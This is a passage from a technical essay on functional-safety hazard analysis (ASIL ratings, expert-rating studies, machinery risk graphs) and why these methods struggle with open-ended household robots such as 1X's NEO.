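The steering limit on the hard-shoulder vehicle shows how a team can legitimately lower a rating. The goal of staying within the hard shoulder markings had ASIL D until the team separated steering errors beyond the specified angle from those within it. They rated an error beyond the angle S3, E4 and C3, because the truck swings across the motorway in an arc towards the guardrail on the far side. With an error within the angle, the truck drifts sideways at about 0.4 metres per second, so controllability improves to C2 for trucks or C1 for cars. The new goal of enforcing the limit received ASIL D, and the goal of staying within the markings fell to ASIL B.

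The team used a steering limit without breaking the rule that a team must ignore planned safety mechanisms, because it still rated the worst event as though nothing would prevent it. The event is still in the table, and some part of the vehicle still has to meet the D requirement. The team only moved that requirement to a part that can meet it more easily. If the team had lowered the rating by arguing that full steering lock is rare, no part would have had to meet the D requirement.

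The arrangement works only if the limiter is independent of the parts it protects against. If one software fault could both steer the truck off course and disable the limit, the drift would not be slow and the B rating would be too low. ISO 26262 sets a similar condition for dividing a high ASIL between subsystems with lower ASILs. Krisper explains that the subsystems must be independent, redundant and diverse so that a common cause cannot disable them together.

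Teams have a strong incentive to look for lower ratings. Krisper estimates that going from D to C halves the development effort, but cites no data. The standard's recommendations for software testing show the difference more concretely. According to Khastgir and colleagues, it highly recommends comparing the finished code with the design model for C and D but only recommends it for A and B, and it highly recommends deliberately injecting faults only for D. Khastgir and colleagues also write that the car industry is always driven towards lower levels to keep costs down, and that this bias can make ratings inconsistent. A real design change and a generous rating both produce a lower letter in the last column, so a reviewer has to read the reasons to tell them apart.

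### What the experts have to go on

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines the classes but gives no procedure for choosing between them. Its examples are in an annex labelled informative, so a team need not follow them.

To rate exposure, German companies can use a catalogue of driving situations that their industry association, the VDA, derived from statistics (*Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development*, 2020). Teams can still interpret the wording of the classes differently. Krisper asks whether the "great majority" of drivers means 51% or 99%, and where "a few times a year" ends and "once a month" begins. A team can also choose to measure exposure by how often a situation occurs or by its share of operating time, and the choice can change the class.

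SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) gives a method and example results for rating severity, but only for collisions caused by systems that control a vehicle's motion. According to Khastgir and colleagues, an earlier edition had one severity table, based on speed and type of collision, and no guidance on exposure or controllability. The aFAS team found it of limited use because it did not cover work on the hard shoulder. The team had investigated a few aspects of exposure, such as how often vehicles make emergency stops there, but based its severity and controllability ratings entirely on expert opinion.

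Controllability is the only rating that a team could in principle measure by putting drivers in the situation. The car industry's code of practice for driver assistance describes such a test with 20 ordinary drivers, which the system passes if all of them cope. A pass doesn't show that nearly all drivers can cope. If only 85% of all drivers could, 20 in a row would still succeed about 4% of the time, and if 90% could, about 12% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that 99% of drivers can cope, as C1 requires, a team would need to test about 300 drivers in each situation and see no failures. Expert judgement is much cheaper, so it is important to know how reliable it is.

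### Twelve experts and a driverless pod

Khastgir and colleagues tested this in a workshop with 12 specialists from Europe and North America. Eight of them had taken part in the international committee discussions on ISO 26262, and all but one worked for car makers or their suppliers. The specialists rated two hazardous events for a driverless pod with no steering wheel or pedals and a top speed of 25 km/h. In one event the pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it brakes when it should not.

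The participants sat in three groups of four and had 25 minutes per round to agree on ratings. After the first and third rounds, the researchers mixed the groups but left a moderator at each table. Before the third round, the researchers handed out rules that gave a severity class for each combination of obstacle and speeds, and a controllability class based on braking strength, distance, speed and time to collision.

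| Round | Rule-set | Pod hits pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unexpectedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

In the second round, one group thought that a pod driving into a pedestrian needed only ordinary quality management, while the other two wanted the second-strictest level. The rules did not help at first. All three groups had rated this event's severity S3 in the second round, but two changed to S2 when they used the rules. Disagreement about controllability increased for both events.

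For the collision with a pedestrian, the groups disagreed more about exposure than about either of the other ratings. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they expected every group to choose E4. One group said that experts from different cultures see severity and exposure differently, and that they need to know which environment the product is for.

The agreement in the last cell of the table is also weaker than it looks. Two groups rated the severity of unexpected braking S1, and the third rated it S2. Since all three arrived at A, they must also have disagreed about exposure or controllability, and the differences cancelled out in the sum. By then, the participants had discussed the same two events four times, and no comparison group had done so without the rules, so the convergence could have come from the discussion.

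Khastgir and colleagues see signs of improvement, but caution that a rule set must be exhaustive or very well explained, because experts interpret whatever it leaves open. They had shortened theirs for the workshop, and participants filled the gaps with their own assumptions, for instance about whether a collision was head-on or from the side. Some rules were also odd. In eight of twelve otherwise identical cases, a pod travelling below 11 km/h got a worse controllability class than one travelling at 11 to 16 km/h. Participants were told not to question the rules. Even complete agreement on such a rule would not make the rating correct, and the researchers left the validity of the rules to future work.

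Ratings can also vary within a single team. In all but one of the aFAS table's rows where the truck drifts slowly into the traffic lane and a car hits it, the team chose S3 because of the large difference in speed. In the remaining row, where the display shows the wrong operating mode, the team gave the same reason for S2. In the matching row for trucks, it gave C1 for a reason it used elsewhere for C2. With the usual ratings, both events would be ASIL B, but the goal of displaying the correct mode has only ASIL A. The lower ratings may be justified, since someone would also have to be misled by the display, but the team did not record a justification.

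### Experts against ordinary drivers

Galaske, Farid and Bengler, researchers at BMW and the Technical University of Munich, compared experts with laypeople in a driving simulator (*Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*). The experts were 19 BMW employees who had worked on controllability assessments, and the laypeople were 33 people with little or no experience of driver assistance. In some scenarios, a steering assistant suddenly pulled the car to the right on a straight road. In others, the car drove itself while the participant did a visual search task on a screen, until a warning prompted them to take over. They could only brake, because there was an obstacle ahead and oncoming traffic beside it. Each participant went through four scenarios twice and rated how disturbing each one was.

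Experts did not generally agree with one another more closely than laypeople did, although the researchers had expected them to. The spread of the ratings differed significantly between the groups in only one of the eight runs. Experts gave harsher ratings on average in all eight, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. Repeating a scenario affected both groups about equally. The participants rated disturbance and did not choose a class from C0 to C3, so the results do not translate directly into ASILs. The results do suggest that a company cannot replace a large panel of drivers with a smaller panel of experts and expect the same precision.

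*Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* (2015) describes a simulator study with 15 experts, 49 ordinary drivers and seven scenarios of partially automated driving. The study examined whether experts gave the same rating when they judged a scenario again, and how confident both groups were in their judgements.

The most recent figure is much more encouraging. Wu and colleagues had two safety engineers independently review each of their 3,000 cases. The two agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. But they had trained together on definitions and borderline cases, and they were checking ratings from earlier workshops, which makes agreement easier than rating each case from scratch. All the cases also concerned one malfunction, and a large share were rated QM, which makes agreement by chance more likely.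 The 90% therefore shows what trained reviewers can achieve with familiar material. The workshop discussed earlier is closer to what happens when separate teams assess a new kind of vehicle.

Wu and colleagues also tried to reproduce the engineers' ratings with a few simple rules, such as S3 for any pedestrian or cyclist. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, the rules scored 0.444 for severity, 0.145 for controllability and 0.113 for exposure. More careful rules would presumably do better, but a few obvious features of a scene are not enough to reconstruct the experts' judgments.

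Simulation can remove some of the guesswork. Sini and Violante (2020), in *A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis*, switched off an emergency braking system in a vehicle simulator and ran standard test scenarios. They used the difference in speed at the moment of impact to rate severity, and the time left before the collision to rate controllability. Two teams using the same simulation would get the same speeds and times, but they would still have to agree on the boundaries between classes. Sini and Violante adapted theirs from tables in earlier work, including the rule-set from the pod workshop. Teams also cannot use the simulator to find out how often a situation occurs on real roads.

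### How machinery and robot standards rate risk

ISO 12100 breaks the probability of harm into three elements: how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and how far people can avoid or limit the harm. The ASIL table does not include the likelihood of the event, and the team assumes the fault has occurred. ISO 12100 does not prescribe a scale, so machine builders can choose their own matrix or scoring system. The mammography team, for instance, used levels from "High" down to "Annoyance".

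When safety depends on a control system, as with a sensor that stops a robot arm, designers commonly use the risk graph in another machinery standard, ISO 13849-1. It asks three questions with two possible answers each:

- Is the injury slight and normally reversible (S1), or serious and normally irreversible, including death (S2)?
- Are people exposed to the hazard seldom or briefly (F1), or often or for a long time (F2)?
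- Can they avoid the harm under certain conditions (P1), or hardly at all (P2)?

The answers lead to a required performance level from a (lowest) to e (highest). This graph also reduces to a sum, in which S2 adds two points and F2 and P2 add one each. Totals from 0 to 4 give levels a to e. Severity therefore counts as much as the other two questions together, whereas in the ASIL table a step in any rating has the same effect. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, uses the same performance levels for safety-related control functions.

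Each question has only two answers, so there is less to argue about, but a disagreement on one question changes the result by a whole level, or by two for severity. The manufacturer sells the same soup robot to households where the risk ratings would differ. For an adult sitting at a table, a team might choose S2 for a serious scald, F1 because the robot comes close only briefly, and P1 because the adult can see it coming, which gives level c. In the house with two toddlers who play around the robot all day, the answers would be S2, F2 and P2, which gives level e.

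### Rating a robot with no driver

Severity means the same for a home robot as for a car, but the car industry's tables are little help in estimating it because they cover collisions. Under the rule-set from the pod workshop, a collision between a vehicle travelling below 11 km/h and an almost stationary pedestrian is rated S0. A collision with a robot moving at walking pace would also be rated S0, whether the robot's gripper held a sponge or a bowl of boiling soup. The team would have to rate the injury based on the object and the person, both of which change from one instruction to the next.

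Exposure loses more of its meaning for a home robot. The classes refer to an average driver or the great majority of drivers, and the German catalogue can put numbers on them because cars have been in use long enough to provide records. The manufacturer of a new kind of home robot has no such records. Even with good data, an average could mislead, because a robot may carry hot soup past a small child daily in one home and never in the next. How often the situation arises also depends partly on the route and timing the robot chooses.

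Controllability has the same problem with averages, and another because it is defined mainly in terms of the driver. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) states that the rating generally rises to C3 at level 3 and above on the industry's 0-to-5 automation scale, because the person in the car may be unable to take control. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, likewise found that the same hazard can have different ASILs at different levels of automation. Changing the rating from C1 to C3 reduces the number of QM results in the table from nine of the twelve combinations of severity and exposure to three.

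If there is no driver, the people nearby have to avoid the harm. The aFAS team relied on this when they rated a driverless truck's failure to react to an obstacle on the hard shoulder. They reasoned that a person in front of the truck could easily step aside because it moves so slowly, and chose S2, E2 and C1, so obstacle detection needed only QM. A healthy adult could step away from a household robot just as easily, but a toddler, a sleeping person or someone in a wheelchair might not be able to. Changing C1 to C3 would raise the truck's rating to ASIL A. If people were also in its way as often as they are in a robot's way in a kitchen (E4), the rating would be ASIL C.

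A cautious manufacturer could choose C3 throughout, because nobody is driving, and E4 throughout, because it cannot show that any situation is rare. These two ratings add up to 7, so severity alone decides whether the result is ASIL B (light injuries), C (severe injuries) or D (possible deaths). Every task in which the robot could bruise someone would need at least ASIL B. In the machinery graph, equally cautious choices leave only two possible levels, c for reversible injuries and e for anything worse.

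## Why the method does not scale to open-ended tasks

The claim that HARA does not scale to general-purpose robots can refer to four different problems. The table may have more rows than a team can analyse. The list of functions may be endless. The robot's own decisions may determine how often it gets into dangerous situations, so the team has no basis for an exposure rating. Or the robot may hurt someone while doing exactly what its owner asked, so there is no malfunction to analyse. These problems need different remedies, and the number of rows and the harm without a malfunction are manageable as long as the tasks are fixed.

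### Too many rows

In its simplest form, a HARA table has one row for each combination of function, deviation, and operational situation, so it stays small if the machine does little. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) applies the aFAS procedure to driverless vehicles in a depot. The analysts used four guidewords to identify eight hazards, then rated them at two speeds (below 10 mph, and 10 to 25 mph) and in two traffic situations (with and without restrictions on pedestrian access), which gives at most 32 combinations.

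A home robot does much more. Suppose a manufacturer lists 50 household tasks, such as serving soup, emptying the dishwasher and ironing a shirt, and each has six steps. Applying the five SHARD guidewords to these 300 steps gives 1,500 deviations. Suppose the team also distinguishes five possibilities for who is nearby (nobody, a healthy adult, a frail adult, a child, a pet), four kinds of load (harmless, hot, sharp, heavy), three states of the floor (dry, wet, cluttered), and good or poor light. That makes 120 situations, and pairing each deviation with each situation gives 180,000 rows.

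*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) gives the time needed to analyse three robots with fixed tasks: a walking aid that also helps patients to stand up, and two mobile robot arms that work alongside people in factories. The analysts drew the tasks as diagrams in UML, a standard notation for software design, and applied guidewords to every condition and message in them. They considered 5,207 deviations in total, and each project took less than half a month of one person's time. Assuming a 160-hour working month, that is less than three minutes per deviation.

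At three minutes a row, one analyst would need 9,000 hours, or almost five years, to complete the household table. This estimate is optimistic because the analysts in the three projects dismissed about three-quarters of the deviations without interpreting them further, and their worksheet had a column for severity but none for exposure or controllability. If six experts discussed each row for ten minutes, the table would take 180,000 hours of labour, or 94 working years.

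In practice, a team would filter the rows. For the hard-shoulder vehicle, simple rules reduced 21,312 generated events to 1,462, or about 7%. The same proportion here would leave roughly 12,000 rows. A large company could afford to have one analyst read them in four months, at three minutes each, or to have the six experts discuss them in a little over a year.

The estimate depends on dividing the situations coarsely, because every added factor multiplies the size of the table. The industrial cases that Wu and colleagues collected vary in nine fields, and only three values per field would give 19,683 situations for the one malfunction they studied. Their 3,000 cases came from several projects, so the engineers presumably chose which situations to write down. The number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables needed to describe the surroundings, which He, Fan and colleagues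 (2025) call the curse of dimensionality in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*.

Instead of crossing every factor with every other, a team could list the factors that matter and look only at small groups of them. The number of groups of k factors among n is n!/(k!(n − k)!). For 100 factors, again at three minutes each, it comes to:

| Factors considered together | Combinations | Time for one analyst |
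|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 hours |
| 2 | 4,950 | 6 weeks |
| 3 | 161,700 | 4 years |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 102 years |

The soup accident needs three factors: an open container of hot liquid, a child nearby and hard braking. A team that considered only pairs of factors could find "child and hot soup" and "hard braking and hot soup" and still miss the conflict between protecting the child from a collision and protecting them from the soup. Doubling the list to 200 factors would multiply the number of triples by about eight. Chen and colleagues generate such combinations with a language model and also stopped at three factors to keep the work tractable.

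The HAZOP-UML study, however, reports no combinatorial explosion. The analysts applied guidewords to each message separately and did not combine the results with a list of situations, so a new task adds rows to the table but does not multiply their number. This procedure can miss accidents that depend on the surroundings, as the Bristol group found with its robot waiter.

The number of rows therefore depends on how much work the team can do and how thorough it wants to be. The workload may be a serious problem, since Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025) already lists risk assessment as a critical bottleneck for industrial robots, but more analysts, better filters or software could ease it.

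### A list that never closes

Suppose the team has analysed all 50 tasks and an assessor has signed off the analysis. An owner then asks the robot to hold a stepladder steady while she changes a light bulb. None of the 50 tasks involved a person depending on the robot for balance. Letting go too early was a nuisance when the robot was holding a towel, but now it can cause a fall. Another owner tells the robot to thaw the freezer with a hairdryer, which puts a mains appliance above a puddle. Each request created a new function without any change to the robot's hardware or software.

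*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson et al., 2020) explains that ISO 26262 requires the developer to argue that the safety goals are complete, not just that it made a reasonable effort to find them all. The argument's reviewers must have the highest degree of independence that the standard defines. For a machine with fixed functions, the team can argue that it listed every function, applied every guideword and considered every class of situation. For the home robot, the team cannot truthfully claim to have listed every function, however many analysts the company hires.

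Chen and colleagues describe the robot's functions as "effectively infinite". The number of plans of a given length is finite, but it quickly becomes too large to analyze one by one as plans get longer. A robot with 20 basic skills can arrange them into about ten trillion different ten-step plans, and a list of these would still not include the objects in the owner's cupboards.

The stopping rule from the hard-shoulder project, which ends the analysis when new examples no longer produce new safety goals, is weaker for a robot with open-ended tasks. Suppose a team drew 3,000 instructions at random from real use and none of them needed a new goal. The team could then be 95% confident only that fewer than about one instruction in 1,000 would need one. If 10,000 robots each received 20 instructions a day, up to about 200 instructions a day could still fall outside the analysis. Before the first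 robots are sold, the team would have no real instructions to sample and would have to invent them.

This difficulty comes from open-ended tasks rather than from AI in general. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a presentation from Amazon Robotics, Negri (2026) lists three assumptions behind classical safety standards: engineers fully specify the behaviour at design time, they can enumerate the faults, and validation happens once. Negri holds that none of these is true of AI-based robots in fleets of a million or more. But the example in the presentation is a warehouse robot with one job, carrying storage racks and items between storage and picking stations, and its analysis needed only three system-level hazards and nine unsafe control actions. Learned perception made the robot's failures harder to predict but did not add to its tasks.

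*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), funded by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, is more favourable to the older methods and concludes that engineers can adapt them to simple AI-based systems. Its case study is a small driverless truck that carries raw materials and finished parts around a manufacturing cell. An opaque AI system makes all the steering and speed decisions. Chambers added guidewords such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift" to HAZOP. Using "misinterpretation", for example, the analysis identified that the truck could mistake a reflective floor for open space. The worksheets are conceptual, so they are evidence that engineers can apply the guidewords, but not that doing so identifies every hazard. Still, the study suggests that a team can analyse an AI system if its mission is fixed.

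Chambers also wants to replace one-time assessments with ones triggered by particular events, and warns that even these can miss risks that change over time. A factory might reassess its truck when the model is retrained or the floor plan changes. A home robot would need reassessment every time it received an unfamiliar instruction.

### When the robot chooses its situations

Warg and colleagues, several of whom worked for companies developing self-driving vehicles, raise four objections to using the ISO 26262 procedure for automated driving. One concerns the completeness of the analysis. Drivers expect only limited things from a conventional function such as power steering, which limits the number of relevant situations. An automated vehicle has to cope with whatever happens on the road, so the number is "virtually infinite" unless the developers restrict its operational design domain (the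 conditions it is designed for) very tightly. This objection applies with more force to home robots, because their tasks are open-ended as well as their situations, while the vehicle has only one task.

The objection to exposure ratings is that an automated vehicle's earlier decisions, such as how fast to approach a crossing and how much distance to leave, affect which situations it meets. In a car with a human driver, a team can take exposure from statistics, because the brakes do not influence how often the driver meets a pedestrian.

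Warg and colleagues illustrate this with a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. A human driver who brakes fully for a pedestrian expects more than that, so the HARA team has to estimate how often drivers need to brake harder. An automated vehicle that detects the fault can slow down and leave more room. If developers program it to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² for passenger comfort, it will plan ahead and very rarely need to brake much harder than 4 m/s². The exposure rating is supposed to help determine the design requirements, but the team can't assign the rating until it knows the design.

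He and colleagues express the same dependence in a formula. They define the remaining risk as the average of f(x) over all scenarios x, where f(x) is 1 if the scenario turns out unsafe and 0 otherwise. The scenarios follow a probability distribution P(x; φ, π), where φ is the machine's behaviour and π is that of its surroundings. HARA treats exposure as depending only on π. But the distribution also depends on φ, so changing the robot's software changes how often each scenario occurs as well as how it ends.

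For example, suppose a child is in the kitchen a quarter of the time when somebody orders soup. A robot that sets off at once will share the kitchen with the child on one trip in four, while a robot that waits for the child to leave might share it on one trip in fifty, when the child runs back in. The team would like to give the second robot a lower exposure rating, but the waiting also depends on software, and if that fails, exposure returns to one trip in four. The team would have to ignore a planned safety mechanism when rating exposure, and it is hard to say whether waiting for the child is such a mechanism or simply how the robot works.

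Some exposure is still an input to the analysis. He et al. distinguish variables that are almost independent of the machine, such as the weather, from those that it strongly affects. Whether a household has small children belongs to the first kind. A home robot is also less able than a car to avoid hazardous situations, because its owner can order it into them. If the owner tells it to take soup to a child, no choice of route or timing will keep the soup away from the child. Exposure therefore depends on the owner's requests, which the manufacturer does not control, as well as on the design.

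Warg and colleagues also object that a team can no longer identify hazards separately from the situations in which they cause harm. Weak brakes are a hazard in a conventional car on any road, but in an automated vehicle they are dangerous only if the vehicle fails to adapt. The objection partly applies to robots. A weak gripper is harmless if the robot accounts for the weakness and does not lift a full pan. But an arm that swings out of control is a hazard regardless of what information the planner has, so a conventional list of malfunctions still works for faults of that kind.

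Warg and colleagues' remaining objection is that HARA treats frequencies as valid everywhere. The chance of snow depends on the season, and the chance of a pedestrian crossing depends on the time and the street. A single rating has to cover all these conditions, which can make the design too conservative. They propose letting the vehicle use data for its current location. The objection applies fully to household robots, because homes differ at least as much as roads, as the soup robot's two households showed. A robot could learn that nobody under 60 lives in its flat, but it would also have to notice when children visit.

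### Harm without a malfunction

He and colleagues mention a robot that heats a metal bowl in a microwave and could start a fire. Suppose its owner says, "Warm up the leftovers," and the leftovers are in a steel bowl. The robot finds the bowl, puts it in the microwave, sets the timer and presses the button. A HAZOP team would find no deviation because every function worked, even though the robot didn't know, as most adults do, that metal shouldn't go in a microwave.

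A machine can also cause harm in this way when its task is ordinary. In one of Negri's warehouse scenarios, a passing robot blocks another robot's laser scanner for 67 milliseconds, and a worker steps into the blind spot at that moment. In another, a scene with 15 people and eight robots raises the total processing delay to 116 milliseconds, although each component is within its specification. A robot moving at its top speed of 2 metres per second travels another 23 centimetres in that time. Negri notes that in several scenarios the robot operates as designed.

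These cases fall outside ISO 26262 because of how it defines a hazard, but a team can find them with ISO 21448, ISO 12100 or STPA. A team with a fixed list of functions could also ask whether the machine could hurt someone by performing each one correctly. For a reheating function, somebody would probably think of metal bowls.

With open-ended tasks, nobody can ask that question about a function that does not exist yet. Warg and colleagues propose a solution for automated vehicles that works less well for robots. They argue that developers can define a vehicle's intended function as driving safely from A to B, so that any harm is a deviation from that function. This definition is useful because there is nearly always a safe way to drive from A to B, if necessary by going slowly or stopping. A manufacturer could likewise define its robot's function as "carry out the instruction safely". But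 if the owner asks the robot to mix two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas, there is no safe way to carry out the instruction. The robot has to recognize this and refuse, and the definition does not help it do so.

### Who has stated the problem for robots

Chen and colleagues state the problem most directly. They write that HARA enumerates risks for a finite list of functions, while embodied AI works from open-ended instructions, so manual expert analysis cannot keep up. They credit two earlier works with parts of this argument, somewhat generously in both cases.

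Chen and colleagues cite *A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Lasota, Fong and Shah, 2017) for the claims that open-ended tasks in unstructured homes create more risks than anyone can enumerate, and that unpredictable human behaviour makes the number of scenarios explode. The second claim is close to the survey's subject, which is how to keep people safe around robots. But the survey appeared in May 2017, before robots had LLM planners, and Chen and colleagues seem to have made the step from unpredictable people to unlimited instructions themselves.

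The other is an article on verified AI. Chen and colleagues cite its 2022 version for a conflict between an infinite operating domain and "the limited capacity of manual verification". In an earlier version, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry discuss formal verification, in which an algorithm tries to prove that a model of a system has a required property in a model of its environment. Their example is a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where they say it may be impossible even to define all the environment's variables. That supports the claim that the list of situations is open, but it does not concern analysis by hand, since their verifier is a program. They worry that a model broad enough to cover everything would produce so many false alarms that the results would be useless. They also do not discuss robots that take instructions.

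In 2014, the Bristol researchers described the environmental half of the problem when they noticed that most of a robot's tasks might have nothing to do with its mission. Chen and colleagues added the other half, that the mission itself is open-ended, and supported it by argument. Their experiments compare their tool with other ways of prompting language models, not with a team of engineers attempting a HARA for the same robot, so nobody has measured at what point the conventional method stops working.

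### Many tasks, few kinds of harm

A sceptic could argue that the unlimited number of tasks does not matter, because a robot can hurt people in a limited number of ways: it can hit, crush, cut, burn, poison or electrocute them, trip them up, or start a fire. Dropping a pan and dropping a kettle may happen during different tasks but cause the same injury. On this view, a team that can list the injuries and design against each one does not need to know the tasks.

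The published analyses support this up to a point. In the three HAZOP-UML projects, the analysts considered many deviations and arrived at few hazards:

| Robot | Deviations considered | Deviations that led to a safety recommendation | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory co-worker (PHRIENDS project) | 1,694 | 394 | 21 |
| Standing and walking aid (MIRAS project) | 993 | 157 | 16 |
| Factory parts carrier (SAPHARI project) | 2,520 | 86 | 28 |

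The hazards are broad. One hazard for the walking aid is that the patient falls because the robot upsets their balance. A low battery can cause this, but so can other things. The 59 rows for the hard-shoulder vehicle similarly reduced to 17 safety goals, and Negri needed only three hazards for a warehouse of robots.

Warg and colleagues use the same idea to answer their own objection about completeness. They divide all possible accidents and near misses into types according to what the vehicle hits and how fast, for example a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at less than 10 km/h, or at 10 to 70 km/h. If the types cover every object and speed, every conceivable collision belongs to one of them, so the set is complete by definition. They derive one safety goal from each type, without having to list situations. Each goal sets a maximum frequency, taken from a budget for each class of harm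 that they call a quantitative risk norm.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can write a complete set of safety goals for a robot with open tasks. A manufacturer could sort injuries by cause and add a category for anything else, and the list would stay complete whatever new instructions the robot received. For some injuries, it could also set limits that apply to every task. Negri's warehouse robots must not exceed 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person, or 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre. A robot can obey these limits without knowing what is on the rack, because the main danger to people is that the robot runs into them.

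The method works poorly when the danger depends on what the robot is holding or whom it is dealing with. Chen and colleagues describe a robot handling a rose near a balloon. A language model that treated the rose as an ordinary obstacle proposed a speed limit of 0.1 metres per second, but a thorn can burst a balloon at any speed. Their own tool took the thorns into account and limited the force instead. The same reasoning applies to skin, but a general limit on force would not be enough either. A push of 10 newtons through a sponge with a contact area of 10 square centimetres is barely noticeable. If a knife edge applies the same force to one square millimetre of skin, the pressure is 1,000 times higher. To protect people from every load, the manufacturer would have to set the limit low enough for knives, and the robot could then hardly wipe a table.

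Goals can also conflict. "Do not hit anyone" and "do not scald anyone" would both be on the list from the start, but only someone who knows the robot is carrying soup can tell that they conflict on this trip. Warg and colleagues had a related concern about general driving rules, such as obeying the speed limit. Such rules affect how safe the vehicle appears, but it would be hard to show that a set of them is complete, or that following them results in safe behaviour.

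The hazard counts from the HAZOP-UML projects also seem to understate the work involved. The factory co-worker had only 21 hazards, but 394 deviations led to a safety recommendation. Some of those deviations will have shared a recommendation, but the designers still had far more than 21 things to consider. The analysts also found the hazards by going through the deviations. A manufacturer can write "do not make the patient fall" without any analysis, but somebody has to think about the task to learn that the robot must not start lifting a patient when its battery is nearly empty.

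Warg and colleagues acknowledge that their approach moves the study of situations from the writing of safety goals to the later design work, where engineers decide how the vehicle will meet each goal. They consider this the right place for it because the relevant situations depend largely on the design. Car engineers know that they are designing for driving, but the engineers of a home robot would have to turn "do not poison anyone" into something the robot can check while it hands a peanut butter sandwich to a visiting child. The movement is the same for every child but dangerous only for one with an allergy.

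## Limiting the tasks or replacing the list

A manufacturer can make the list finite again by selling a robot that performs fewer tasks. Car makers do this by narrowing the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system may operate. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which lets the driver look away from the road, works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW developed the system. Its simplified product definition also excludes rain and construction sites and requires closed doors and fastened seat belts.

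Under the framework, engineers can respond to each hazardous event by accepting the risk if it is small enough, writing a safety requirement, or changing the product. In one example, a team calculates the highest acceptable failure rate for an automatic lane change, decides that the planned sensors will never meet it, and drops the function. Changing the product usually reduces the risk most, but it can also make the target stricter. BMW compares the system with human drivers, so if the system is limited to conditions in which people have fewer accidents, it has to beat a lower accident rate.

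### A household robot that may not cook

The American company 1X sells a home humanoid called NEO. Merritt (2026) reports that it can do simple jobs such as unloading the dishwasher and watering plants. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the first owners' robots can do only basic tasks by themselves. 1X has blocked cooking for now, and owners can mark rooms that the robot must not enter. Artificial Corner's *From AI Slop to Robotics Slop* adds that several layers of safety systems keep NEO from picking up anything heavy, hot or sharp.

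These restrictions would remove a large part of a household HARA. A robot that never picks up hot things cannot spill hot soup on a child, but it also cannot serve dinner. SMARTmania points out that a robot barred from the bathroom will not clean it. The restrictions also cover parts of the jobs NEO is supposed to do. A dishwasher contains knives, and its plates are hot just after a cycle. The robot must either leave these for the owner or handle them under an exception, which the team would have to analyse.

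For unfamiliar jobs, NEO's owner can book a session with a 1X employee, who guides the robot remotely using a virtual-reality headset. Owners can also guide it this way themselves. A human operator knows that a pan may be hot, so 1X does not need to teach the robot every task before selling it. The company still has to consider what could go wrong when someone performs an unlisted task through the robot's cameras and hands. The sessions also train the robot, which should need less help the next time, and The Robot Report says that owners can train NEO for new tasks. The list of tasks it does alone will therefore grow after the sale, beyond what the original analysis covered.

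Limiting the tasks is still practical for most humanoids now in use. In a 2026 press release, the International Federation of Robotics says that most current applications are specialised and often need a remote operator, and puts worldwide sales of full-size humanoids in 2025 at about 7,000 (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, LiveNews.co.nz, 2026).

A restriction that exists only in the manual achieves much less than one built into the robot. Designers have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and if a robot takes spoken instructions, somebody will ask it to stir a pan. The manufacturer can leave cooking out of the analysis only if the robot reliably refuses to cook, which requires it to recognise cooking in whatever words the owner uses. "Put the pan in the sink" is a washing-up instruction, but the pan may still be hot from the stove.

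### What the standards and the law require

Robot standards allow a machine to have several uses, but the manufacturer is still expected to know what they are. For home robots, the standard in force is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). ISO registered the final draft of its replacement on 24 July 2025, according to ISS, the Serbian standards institute, but IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) still described the revision as a proposal in May 2026.

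An earlier draft of the revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers robots with multiple intended uses if one of them falls within its scope. An annex lists the significant hazards, such as extreme temperatures, collisions and losing balance while carrying a load, and the main clauses set out measures against them. The manufacturer carries out a risk assessment to choose other measures where its robot does not meet these, and for "the particular application being considered", but a general-purpose robot has no particular application. The clause on autonomous decisions and actions comes closest to addressing this problem, and takes up about one page of more than 120.

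According to IEEE Spectrum, Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, objects that the revision covers hazard identification and risk assessment but sets no limits, test methods or enforcement mechanisms for the complexities of people and robots working together. The 2024 draft does have clauses on controlling speed and force, but it defines a "hazardous speed" as one that creates an unacceptable risk, so manufacturers must determine the number through their own assessments.

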